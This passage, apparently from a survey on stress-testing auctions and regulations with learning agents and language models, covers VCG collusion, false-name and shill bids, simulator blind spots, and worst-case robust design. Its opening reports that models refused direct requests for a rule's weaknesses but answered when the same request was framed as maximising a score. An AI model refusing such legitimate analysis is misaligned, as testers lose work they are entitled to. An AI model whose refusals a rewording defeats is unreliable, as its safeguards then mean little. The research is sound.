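Models often refused when the prompt asked outright for weaknesses in a regulation, but almost never when it asked for the highest score under the same rules. A tester who asks directly and gets a refusal or a harmless answer has therefore learned nothing about whether the rules have weaknesses.

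Liu and colleagues propose putting the method to public use by running such a search on a new rule before it takes effect. They describe the output as hypotheses about weaknesses and want experts to check each one before anyone acts on it.

### Checking what a model proposes

That check largely determines how much a model's failings matter. If one prompt in twenty leads a model to a bid that earns more than a truthful one, the other nineteen don't matter, just as with random seeds in reinforcement learning. Nor does it matter whether the model produced a new bid or repeated one from a textbook. The check doesn't help when a model stands in for participants, because its most successful bid doesn't predict the typical one, and an average over twenty prompts doesn't describe any actual population.

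In an auction, a proposed strategy is easy to check because a simulator can compare it with the truthful one. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a language model also worked out the consequences of each plan, so a high score might reflect the model's misreading of the plan. Human annotators accepted 89.8% of a sample of its translations from prose to actions. The trained model also could not reliably predict which of two plans would score higher, which suggests that it was not just learning what the scorer rated highly. But nobody can run a tax or patent law twice with the same participants, so an expert has to judge whether a plan is legal and would be profitable. The 13% of distinct strategies that matched no known amendment in the real regulations may be new loopholes or worthless.

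The strongest argument for language models is that they propose behaviour that a bidding algorithm cannot express. A reinforcement learner whose only action is a number cannot enter under two names or complain about a rival. It also struggles to find a profitable sequence of actions whose first steps lose money. A tester could ask a language model for candidate strategies, program the promising ones, and let a reinforcement learner tune the numbers. None of the studies above tried this combination.

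A loophole that an older model found also stays open until someone changes the rule, whereas measurements of how GPT-4o bids or how GPT-5.4 haggles need repeating with each new version. The newest models in these experiments include GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 5, and their makers have all released newer ones.

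## What can a test with learning agents fail to see?

A test would still miss some failures even if it always found every participant's best deviation, with no sampling error. Regret measures what one participant could gain by deviating alone, so it misses bidders who act together and a bidder who enters under several names. The test also covers only the actions, values and participants in the simulator, and often only one of the equilibria that real participants might reach.

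### Two losers who win for free

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price auction to several items. Bidders report what each item or bundle is worth to them, and the auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each winner pays what her presence costs the other bidders:

payment of i = (highest total value the others could get without i) − (total value the others get in the chosen allocation)

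In a VCG auction with one item, the winner pays the runner-up's bid. The VCG auction is the affine maximiser auction with equal weights and no boosts, so it is strategyproof for the same reason as other affine maximiser auctions.

Suppose there are two items and three bidders. A large bidder values the two items together at 10 and a single item at nothing. Two small bidders each want one item, which they value at 2. If everyone is truthful, the large bidder wins both items. Without her, the others would have got a total value of 4, so she pays 4. The table shows what happens if the small bidders exaggerate while the large bidder stays truthful:

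| Small bidders' bids | Who wins | Small bidders' payments | Small bidders' profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | Large bidder | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 10 and 2 | Small bidders | 8 and 0 | −6 and 2 |
| 10 and 10 | Small bidders | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |

In the second row, the bidder who exaggerates pays 8, because the others could have got 10 without her (if both items went to the large bidder) but get only 2. In the last row, the others could again have got 10 without either one of the small bidders, but the other small bidder now reports a value of 10, so they appear to lose nothing. Neither small bidder gains by raising her bid alone, but together they take both items for free. The seller's revenue falls from 4 to 0, and items worth 10 to the large bidder go to people who value them at 4 in total.

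In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom give a version with two spectrum licences, where the large bidder is willing to pay $2 billion for the pair and each small bidder $0.5 billion for one. They find it unusual that even losing bidders can profit from a joint deviation.

A tester could look for such schemes by giving one learner control of both small bidders and rewarding it with their total profit. But the learner may miss this one. If both small bidders bid the same amount b, between 5 and 10, each wins, pays 10 − b and makes a profit of b − 8. Raising both bids from 2 therefore gains nothing at first, then loses money until the bids pass 8. A learner that changes the bids in small steps, and only when profit rises, would keep bidding the true values of 2.

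The number of possible coalitions is another obstacle. Thirty bidders can form 435 pairs but more than a billion groups of two or more. A tester therefore has to decide which groups are likely to cooperate, such as firms with the same owner or advertisers who use the same agency.

### One bidder under two names

A single bidder can use the same scheme. Suppose the two small bidders are replaced by one who values each item at 2 and the pair at 4. Under her own name, she would have to pay 10 to win both. If she registers twice and bids 10 for one item under each name, she gets both for nothing and gains 4.

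Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, use the term false-name bids for bids that one bidder submits under several names. They point out that on the internet this is easier than colluding, because a second identity may require only another e-mail address. A bidder who would win anyway can also use false names to pay less. In one of their examples, a bidder values each of two items at 7 and the pair at 14, while a rival values the pair at 12. Under one name, she pays 12. If she instead bids her true value of 7 for each item under a different name, each name pays 12 − 7 = 5, for a total of 10.

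A different payment rule can't solve the problem without giving something up. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction for bundles can always give the items to those who value them most and also make truthful bidding under one name best for everyone. The proof works as follows, with a rival who values the pair at 12 throughout:

1. Two bidders each value a different item at 7. They should win, because 14 is more than 12. Either of them would also have won with a bid just above 5 and paid no more than that bid. The auction therefore can't charge either of them more than 5, or she would gain by bidding lower.
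2. One bidder values each item at 7 and the pair at 14. She could pose as the two bidders in step 1 and pay at most 10, so the auction can't charge her more than 10 under her own name.
3. One bidder values each item at 5.5 and the pair at 11. The rival should win. But if she claims the values in step 2, she gets both items for at most 10 and gains at least 1, so truthful bidding isn't best for her.

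The VCG auction resists false names when the items are substitutes for every bidder, meaning that a higher price for one item never makes a bidder want less of another. Ausubel and Milgrom show that this condition also rules out profitable schemes by losing bidders. For example, if the large bidder values each item at 5, instead of valuing only the pair, the small bidders can still win by bidding 10 each, but each pays 5 for an item worth 2 to her.

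The condition is demanding because a single bidder who needs items together can bring back all of these problems if the other bidders have suitable values, and such bidders are a main reason to sell bundles. Yokoo and colleagues also require the reported values to satisfy the condition, because one bidder's false report could make using false names profitable for another. An auctioneer could enforce this by rejecting other reports, but that would prevent bidders who need a bundle from reporting that need.

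The condition also does not stop every coalition. In a second-price auction for one item, the bidder with the highest value can pay the runner-up to bid nothing. Yokoo and colleagues note that resistance to coalitions and resistance to false names are independent properties, so a tester has to check each separately.

Sellers also bid under false names. If the two highest bids in a second-price auction are 0.8 and 0.3, a seller who adds a fake bid of 0.7 raises the price from 0.3 to 0.7. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) cites a 2020 finding by Chen and colleagues that nearly 10% of bidders on eBay Motors are shill bidders, who place such bids. The paper notes that much of auction theory leaves cheating by sellers and collusion to enforcement outside the auction. A test that treats only the buyers as players does the same. A tester can add the seller as a player and let each learner open extra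 accounts, but has to think of these actions first.

### What the simulator leaves out

Wellman and colleagues use different names for the game that an analyst solves and the games it stands for:

| Game | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Empirical game | Estimated payoffs for the strategies that the analyst has included |
| True game | The exact average payoffs for those strategies |
| Base game | The exact payoffs for every strategy that the simulator allows |
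| Underlying game | The real situation, including whatever the simulator leaves out or gets wrong |

More simulation brings the empirical game closer to the true game, and a better search for strategies brings the analysis closer to the base game, but neither brings the analysis closer to the underlying game. For example, if the simulator gives each bidder only one account, a learner can't discover how to bid under false names, however long it trains.

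Some of the missing actions take place before the auction. Ausubel and Milgrom give an example in which a large bidder would pay $2 billion for a pair of licences and two small firms would each pay $2 billion for one. With truthful bids in a VCG auction, the small firms win and pay nothing. If they merged first, the merged firm would pay $2 billion, so they would merge only if combining their operations added more than $2 billion in value. The auction thus discourages mergers that would create value, but a simulator with a fixed list of bidders can't show this.

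The simulator may also be wrong about what bidders want or can afford. The VCG auction is strategyproof only if bidders have no binding budget limits. In another of Ausubel and Milgrom's examples, firm A values one licence at $1 billion and two at $2 billion, but can't bid more than $1.2 billion in total. Firm B bids $0.8 billion for one licence. Firm C will bid either $1.1 billion for one licence or nothing, and A doesn't know which.

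- If C bids nothing, A does best by winning both licences. Her bid of $1.2 billion for the pair has to beat B's bid plus her own bid for a single licence, so her single bid must be below $0.4 billion.
- If C bids $1.1 billion, A can win only one licence, and her single bid has to beat B's $0.8 billion.

No bid is best in both cases. A low single bid costs A $0.2 billion in profit if C bids, and a high one costs her the same amount if C doesn't. In a simulator without budgets, A's measured regret would be zero because she could bid her true values.

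The VCG auction also stops being strategyproof when a bidder's value depends on what others know. A company bidding for an oil field, for example, might lower its own estimate if it learned that its rivals' surveys had found little oil. A simulator that gives every bidder a fixed, known value leaves this out.

A tester can repeat the test with different budgets and kinds of values, and can ask people who know the market which actions are missing. Records of real auctions also help, but they can mislead an analyst who assumes that bidders are truthful. In the VCG example, such an analyst would see two bids of 10 and conclude that the small bidders value the items at 10. In a simulator built on those values, the auction would appear to give the items to the right people, even though the bids came from collusion.

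### Which equilibrium will participants reach?

The collusive bids in the VCG example are also a Nash equilibrium. If one small bidder bids 10, the other wins for free whether she bids 2 or 10, so she has no reason to change her bid. The large bidder would have to pay 20 to win. Truthful bidding and collusion therefore both have zero regret, so the seller can't use regret to predict whether bidders will bid truthfully, which earns her 4, or collude, which earns her nothing.

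Learning agents may settle on one of the two equilibria for reasons that don't apply to people. Suppose each small bidder can bid only 2 or 10, and bids 10 with probability p. A bid of 2 then earns 6(1 − p) more than a bid of 10. Replicator dynamics, which shift probability towards strategies that earn more, will reduce p from any starting point below 1. The tester would find truthful bidding and forecast revenue of 4. But two human bidders who can talk to each other could easily agree to both bid 10.

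One remedy is to run the learners many times and report all the equilibria they reach, as d'Eon and colleagues did for spectrum auctions. That would not help in this example, because every run would end with the agents reporting truthfully.

Another remedy is to model how participants settle on an equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues describe a method Peyton Young proposed in 1993. The analyst assumes that participants keep adjusting their strategies and occasionally make mistakes, then calculates how often each combination of strategies occurs in the long run as mistakes become very rare. The method gives a single answer even when there are several equilibria, but that answer depends on the assumed learning process, which may not resemble how participants choose their bids.

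### Searching for the worst response

A designer can also prepare for the equilibrium that would be worst for her. Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, argue that ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning can make a mechanism look better than it is, because it samples some of the rational responses and may miss the harmful ones. They want the rule that does best when participants respond in the worst way within a stated set of behaviours:

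max over rules of (min over responses in the set of the designer's payoff)

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no agent gains by switching to one fixed action. Finding the equilibrium that is worst for the designer is NP-hard. In some games, even finding one that is any worse for the designer than the best is NP-hard.

The problem is easier in smooth games, where an equilibrium can be only so much worse than the best possible outcome. Zhao and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can then find an approximate equilibrium whose harm to the designer is at least a fixed share of the worst case. In congestion games where delays grow in proportion to traffic, that share is 40%. If the algorithm finds a harm of 40, the worst case could be as high as 100, apart from a small error term.

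For larger problems, they use a practical method without this guarantee:

1. Estimate each agent's regret from its current strategy.
2. If the regret is above a chosen slack ε, increase the weight λ on that agent's own payoff. If it is below ε, reduce the weight. (The published pseudocode has the opposite sign, which is probably a misprint.)
3. Train the agents to maximise (λ × own payoff − designer's payoff) / (1 + λ), then repeat.

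With λ = 4, an agent puts 80% of the weight on its own payoff and 20% on hurting the designer. The agents therefore look for ways to harm the designer that barely reduce their own payoffs.

The VCG example shows why this can help. Let the seller's revenue be the designer's payoff, and suppose each small bidder starts by bidding 2 or 10 with equal probability. If λ stays at 0.5, the two bids have these training payoffs:

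| Own bid | Rival bids 2 | Rival bids 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.67 | −4.67 | −3.67 |
| 10 | −7.33 | 0.67 | −3.33 |

The bid of 10 now does slightly better on average, so replicator dynamics increase its probability, which makes it do better still, until the learners collude. Their regret in the real auction is zero, so the collusion is an equilibrium of that auction, and ordinary training would not have found it. With λ above 2/3, however, the same learners would go back to truthful bidding, so this method can also fail to find the worst case.

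### Participants unlike the training agents

A rule can also fail because participants are slightly less rational than the agents in the test. If a seller charges 0.8 to a buyer who values the item at 0.8, she relies on him saying yes when he has nothing to gain. To account for such cases, Zhao and colleagues allow responses in which each agent's regret is at most the slack. This covers participants who make small mistakes or whose payoffs differ a little from the designer's estimates.

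They first tested the method in randomly generated games with four players, one of them the designer. Designers trained against ordinary learning agents averaged 104 against agents of the same kind and −232 against agents who were strongly motivated to hurt them. Designers trained with the new method and a slack of 50 averaged 221 against the ordinary agents and −53 against the hostile ones. The results were noisy, with a reported margin of ±81 on the 221. For every method, the averages cover only the best ten of 20 training runs, chosen in a separate validation environment.

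The second test used the AI Economist, a simulated economy in which a program sets taxes and learning agents work, trade and pay them. The score multiplies a measure of equality by total income. Zhao and colleagues trained the tax policies on one kind of taxpayer, then tested them on others who were more or less averse to risk, or who acted more randomly:

| Tax policy | Same taxpayers as in training | Less risk-averse | More risk-averse | Much more random |
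|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 326 | 527 | 162 | 112 |
| Saez formula | 381 | 597 | 189 | 127 |
| Ordinary training | 386 | 628 | 123 | 129 |
| Training against worst responses | 375 | 646 | 164 | 131 |
| Best policy in the study | 386 | 683 | 189 | 135 |

The Saez formula is a standard method of estimating the best tax rates. The last row includes policies trained on the same taxpayers used in the test. Training against worst responses offered some protection, since the resulting policies scored 41 points higher than ordinarily trained ones on the more risk-averse taxpayers and only slightly lower, by 11 points, on the original ones.

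Zhao and colleagues go further and claim that their policy was within the standard error of the best result for every type of taxpayer, but that holds at most for the original taxpayers. With more risk-averse taxpayers, their policy scored 164 ± 9, the Saez formula scored 189 ± 1, and having no taxes did about as well as their policy. The 15% welfare improvement they report seems to be relative to no taxes, and ordinary training achieved 18% by the same measure.

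### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

One objection to designing a rule for every conceivable opponent is that it would be a poor rule for real people. Wellman and colleagues note that worst-case assumptions are generally unrealistic unless one player's gain is another's loss, because they leave out what the other players want. Taken literally, such assumptions also can't rank auctions by revenue if people are free to leave, because the worst case under every design is that nobody bids and revenue is zero.

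The reply is that the designer can limit how much participants would give up to behave badly. Suppose a seller must choose between prices of 0.5 and 0.75 for a buyer who values the item at 0.8. Refusing to buy costs the buyer 0.3 at the lower price and 0.05 at the higher one. If the slack is 0.1, the buyer may refuse every time at the higher price but only a third of the time at the lower one. The seller's guaranteed average revenue depends on the slack:

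| Average regret allowed | Guaranteed revenue at 0.5 | Guaranteed revenue at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.3 or more | 0 | 0 |

The seller should charge 0.75 with no slack and 0.5 with a slack of 0.1. With a slack of 0.3, the test no longer helps her choose. She can therefore get useful guidance from a test with moderate slack that she would not get from one with perfectly rational buyers.

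Choosing the slack is hard. Zhao and colleagues give a formula for the slack needed to cover each kind of irrationality, but for participants who plan ahead, the result always exceeds the largest payoff in the game. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, nobody can have that much regret, so the set excludes nothing and the objection applies in full. In the tax experiment, they set the slack to −30. Regret can't be negative, but an estimate of it can be if the search finds only deviations that do worse. The −30 is therefore a training setting and doesn't indicate how irrational taxpayers can be before the policy fails.

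Zhao and colleagues suggest that future work could base the set of responses on historical data or knowledge of the field. A seller might look at how often past buyers refused a good offer and how much they lost by refusing. This would exclude behaviour that no past buyer has shown, but those buyers were responding to the old rules. A new rule may give buyers their first reason to collude or open a second account, and the seller's records would contain no sign of either.
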